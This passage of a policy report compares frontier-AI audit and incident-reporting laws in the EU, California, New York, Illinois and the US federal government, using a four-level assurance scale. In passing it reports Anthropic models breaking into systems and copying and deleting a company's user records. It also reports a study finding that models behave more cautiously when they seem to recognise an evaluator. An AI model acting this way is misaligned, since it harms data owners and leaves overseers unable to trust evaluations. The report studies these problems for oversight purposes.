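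The Act works much less well for Anthropic's internal research model. It may not apply to a model that the developer never sells or puts into service, however capable the model is. The exemption would then protect the models the public knows least about, and it might give companies a reason to keep their strongest models private for longer.

Virkkunen said in October that existing rules are perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). If the courts accept the lawyers' reading, EU law will have much the same pre-release gap that British MPs found in UK law.

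### California and New York: published promises

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, secure their models' weights and use third parties to check their work. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model. If a company breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law protects certain employees who report dangers, and their reports may be the attorney general's best chance of learning that a company has broken its framework.

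Unlike the EU's Act, SB 53 expressly covers developers' internal use of their own models. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from that use, normally every three months.

The law is much narrower on incidents. A catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. As the legislature passed it, SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of event:

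- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has actually happened
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to escape control, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk

The developer has 15 days to report, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

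The break-ins by Anthropic's models do not fit any of these well. Opus 4.7 copied and deleted a real company's user records, but nobody died or was injured, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. Anthropic says its models did not try to hide what they did. California's frontier safety law could therefore have been in force all year without entitling the state to a report on these break-ins, the best-known failures of frontier safety.

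New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows California's approach more closely after amendments. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

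Neither law requires an independent audit. A developer must describe how it uses outside assessors, but it chooses them and decides what they see. Despite its weaknesses, the DSA does require someone from outside the company to examine its records.

### Illinois, and who may call themselves an auditor

Illinois went further in 2026. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires frontier developers to hire an independent third party for an audit every year. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains that the law sets rules on access, on keeping records and on publishing the results. Developers must also publish a safety framework and update it yearly, and issue a report before they deploy a new or modified frontier model. (The coalition is an advocacy group that commented on the Illinois bill while legislators were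 drafting it.)

In California, outsiders can read a company's promise to isolate its test environments in its published framework. The Illinois audit should make such a framework more useful, because an independent auditor would have a reason to check whether the company keeps that promise.

A company writes its own framework, so it can make an audit easier to pass by promising less. And if the main result of a bad audit is that the public can read about it, Illinois may repeat New York City's experience with hiring tools, where publicity put little pressure on employers. But publicity could work better in Illinois, because there are only a few frontier developers, and journalists, insurers and business customers would read the reports more closely than job applicants read impact ratios.

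California's newest laws deal with the auditors instead of the developers. SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups that will draw up standards and procedures for "independent verification organizations". AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bans anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia's HB 797 calls for a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

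These laws respond to a problem in New York City, where anyone without a financial stake could call themselves a bias auditor. But California has yet to write the standards for joining its register of auditors. If the register opens before the standards are written, it could give weak auditors an official-looking credential.

### The federal government: voluntary access and export controls

No US federal law requires audits of frontier models. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement.

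On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Bertuzzi attributes this to concerns about what Anthropic's Mythos-based model could do in cyberattacks. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

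This was much faster than anything the EU has done with the AI Act. It also shows that a government can take a frontier model off the market for almost three weeks without an AI-specific law. Supporters could also argue that the officials best placed to judge a cyber threat often cannot publish what they know.

The administration's testing is hard to call an audit, because an audit compares evidence with a stated criterion. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, by The Information (November 2026), reports that the administration was still withholding details of its framework in early November. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what Anthropic's models failed, what changed by 1 July, or whether a competitor's model would have failed too. A politically connected company might expect gentler treatment, and outsiders could not show whether it had received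 it.

### Four levels of assurance

The laws differ so much that a common scale is useful for comparing them. Brundage and colleagues offer one in a January 2026 proposal. Some caution is warranted because several contributors work at organisations that evaluate or insure AI and would gain from a larger market for audits, though others work at universities.

The audits would cover any company whose models are no more than a year behind the best. They would examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, theft of models or user data, and social effects such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. They would look at the whole company, including its hardware, its internal use of AI and how it makes decisions about safety. An audit of the models alone could easily have missed Anthropic's main security failure, a misunderstanding with a contractor about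 a network connection.

Each audit would then state how much confidence it justifies, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

- **AAL-1** matches the best of current practice. The auditor still depends heavily on what the company says, and can mainly speak about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risk across the company. They want the leading developers to reach it soon.
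- **AAL-3** takes still less on trust and covers the relevant systems, processes and risks more fully. It is not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons.
- **AAL-4** would let the auditor rule out any significant deception by the company. It is not feasible yet either.

A company might claim that its hacking exercises have no internet connection. At the first level, an auditor might read the company's description of the set-up and try one exercise. At the second, the auditor might also inspect the network, read records of past runs and interview the contractor. At the fourth, the auditor would need to show that the company had not altered the records or hidden a second test network, which is extremely hard when the company owns all the machines.

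For the higher levels, auditors need to see how a company trains its models, uses its computing power and makes decisions, and they need to talk to staff. Brundage and colleagues accept that companies have real secrets, so they suggest, for instance, that only some members of the audit team read the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

Their conditions for independence address several problems seen in platform audits. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, as X may have done. People would have to wait before moving from an auditor to a developer or the reverse. The company could correct factual errors in a report but not influence its conclusions. Boards, executives and sometimes regulators would get the full report, while the public might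 get a shortened one.

### Where each law falls on the scale

None of these laws uses the four levels, so the last column of the table is an estimate.

| Law or measure | Whom it covers | Outside examiner | Possible consequence | Approximate level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: Article 55 and the code | Models above 10²⁵ operations | Evaluators the developer finds, with exceptions | Fine of up to 3% of turnover | Up to AAL-1 |
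| AI Act: evaluation under Article 92 | General-purpose models | AI Office or experts the Commission appoints | Orders, withdrawal, fine | Up to AAL-2 |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties need $500 million in revenue | None required | Up to $1 million per violation | Below AAL-1 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, from 2027 | None required | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Below AAL-1 |
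| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Independent auditor, every year | Publication of results | AAL-1 or AAL-2, depending on access |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors | Not applicable | Unregistered firms may not audit | None of their own |
| US federal access before release | Top models | Government | Delay or withdrawal | Unclear, because the framework is secret |

The EU's evaluation power gives the deepest access in the table, but the Commission may never use it on a given model. Illinois requires an audit every year, though the auditor may get less access. Combining the two would be better than either alone. The yearly auditor could examine every developer in moderate depth, and the Commission could save its few experts for companies where the auditor or a whistleblower has found something worrying.

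Even a thorough evaluation under Article 92 would not quite amount to AAL-2, because it examines a model, while AAL-2 covers the company. The Commission can fill some of the gap by demanding documents under Article 91. Fortune reports that the Commission also reserves the right to interview a company's staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors with a million documents achieve as little as auditors with none. He said they "need access to people, primarily".

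### Are there enough auditors?

All of these laws will depend on the same small group of qualified people. Chiodo thinks an audit team has to match the development team role for role, because a team cannot audit a job that none of its members understands. Christoph describes the EU's pool of qualified independent evaluators as even thinner than the AI Office's own staff. The Code of Practice excuses developers that cannot find an evaluator, evidently in anticipation of a shortage.

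That excuse could create a problem, because a developer that makes its terms unattractive enough can more easily report that nobody suitable applied.

Brundage and colleagues believe that demand for audits will increase the supply. They propose that governments require audits when buying AI and clarify which AI risks insurers cover, so that insurers have a reason to ask for audits. They also propose accreditation for auditors, legal protection for good-faith safety research, and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms.

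Demand would probably bring more auditors, but not necessarily good ones. When employers in New York needed bias audits, firms emerged to supply them, and one auditor used scores from a random-number function. Accreditation therefore has to grow with the market. California is taking a reasonable approach by working on standards for auditors before requiring anyone to hire them. Illinois required audits first, which may make its early audits worse.

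### Are the standards good enough?

Krywko reports that there is no agreed standard for a rigorous audit of a frontier model. According to the Transparency Coalition, the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk is a voluntary one that the US standards institute NIST published in 2023. A law that requires audits before a standard is agreed may therefore produce only paperwork.

This objection is strong for questions about how a model behaves. In August 2026, the research lab Transluce reported that frontier models answered more cautiously and reasoned at greater length when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. The researchers kept the tasks the same and changed only the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do. The EU can have logging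 switched off to hide an evaluator from the company, but the model may still recognise the evaluator.

The objection that AI testing is immature is much weaker for security and for a company's own claims. If a company states that its models have no internet access, an auditor can check whether the network is closed without a mature science of AI testing. Several of the most useful findings in the Canadian and British privacy audits were of this kind. Auditors could reasonably concentrate on such claims in a first audit and state that their conclusions about conduct are tentative.

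### Can a yearly audit keep up?

Anthropic's January incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6. By September the company was comparing Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. An auditor who visited each January would have missed most of what happened between those months, and a report on the January models would have been of limited use by autumn.

Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusion about a model should lapse when the company changes the model in a relevant way, and that a new release or a serious incident should trigger a fresh review. Software would monitor what changes daily, while the full yearly examination would cover what changes slowly, such as how the company makes decisions and whether staff feel able to raise concerns.

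Much of what went wrong at Anthropic happened slowly. The unsafe network arrangement affected several models over several months, so an audit at almost any point in that period could have found it.

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies. They would be able to see roughly as much as a company's internal risk staff can, and could publish what they found. This would address the complaint that evaluators arrive too late, but critics doubt that they would stay independent. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo imagines the auditors having Friday drinks with the staff and then finding it hard to criticise their friends.

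Amodei would also let the company remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material from the published findings, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Edwards expects politics and business to influence what the company removes. To guard against this, evaluators could be allowed to send the complete version to a regulator, who could see what the company had cut. Rotating evaluators between companies might also keep them from becoming too friendly with staff, though the companies would worry about evaluators taking their secrets to competitors.
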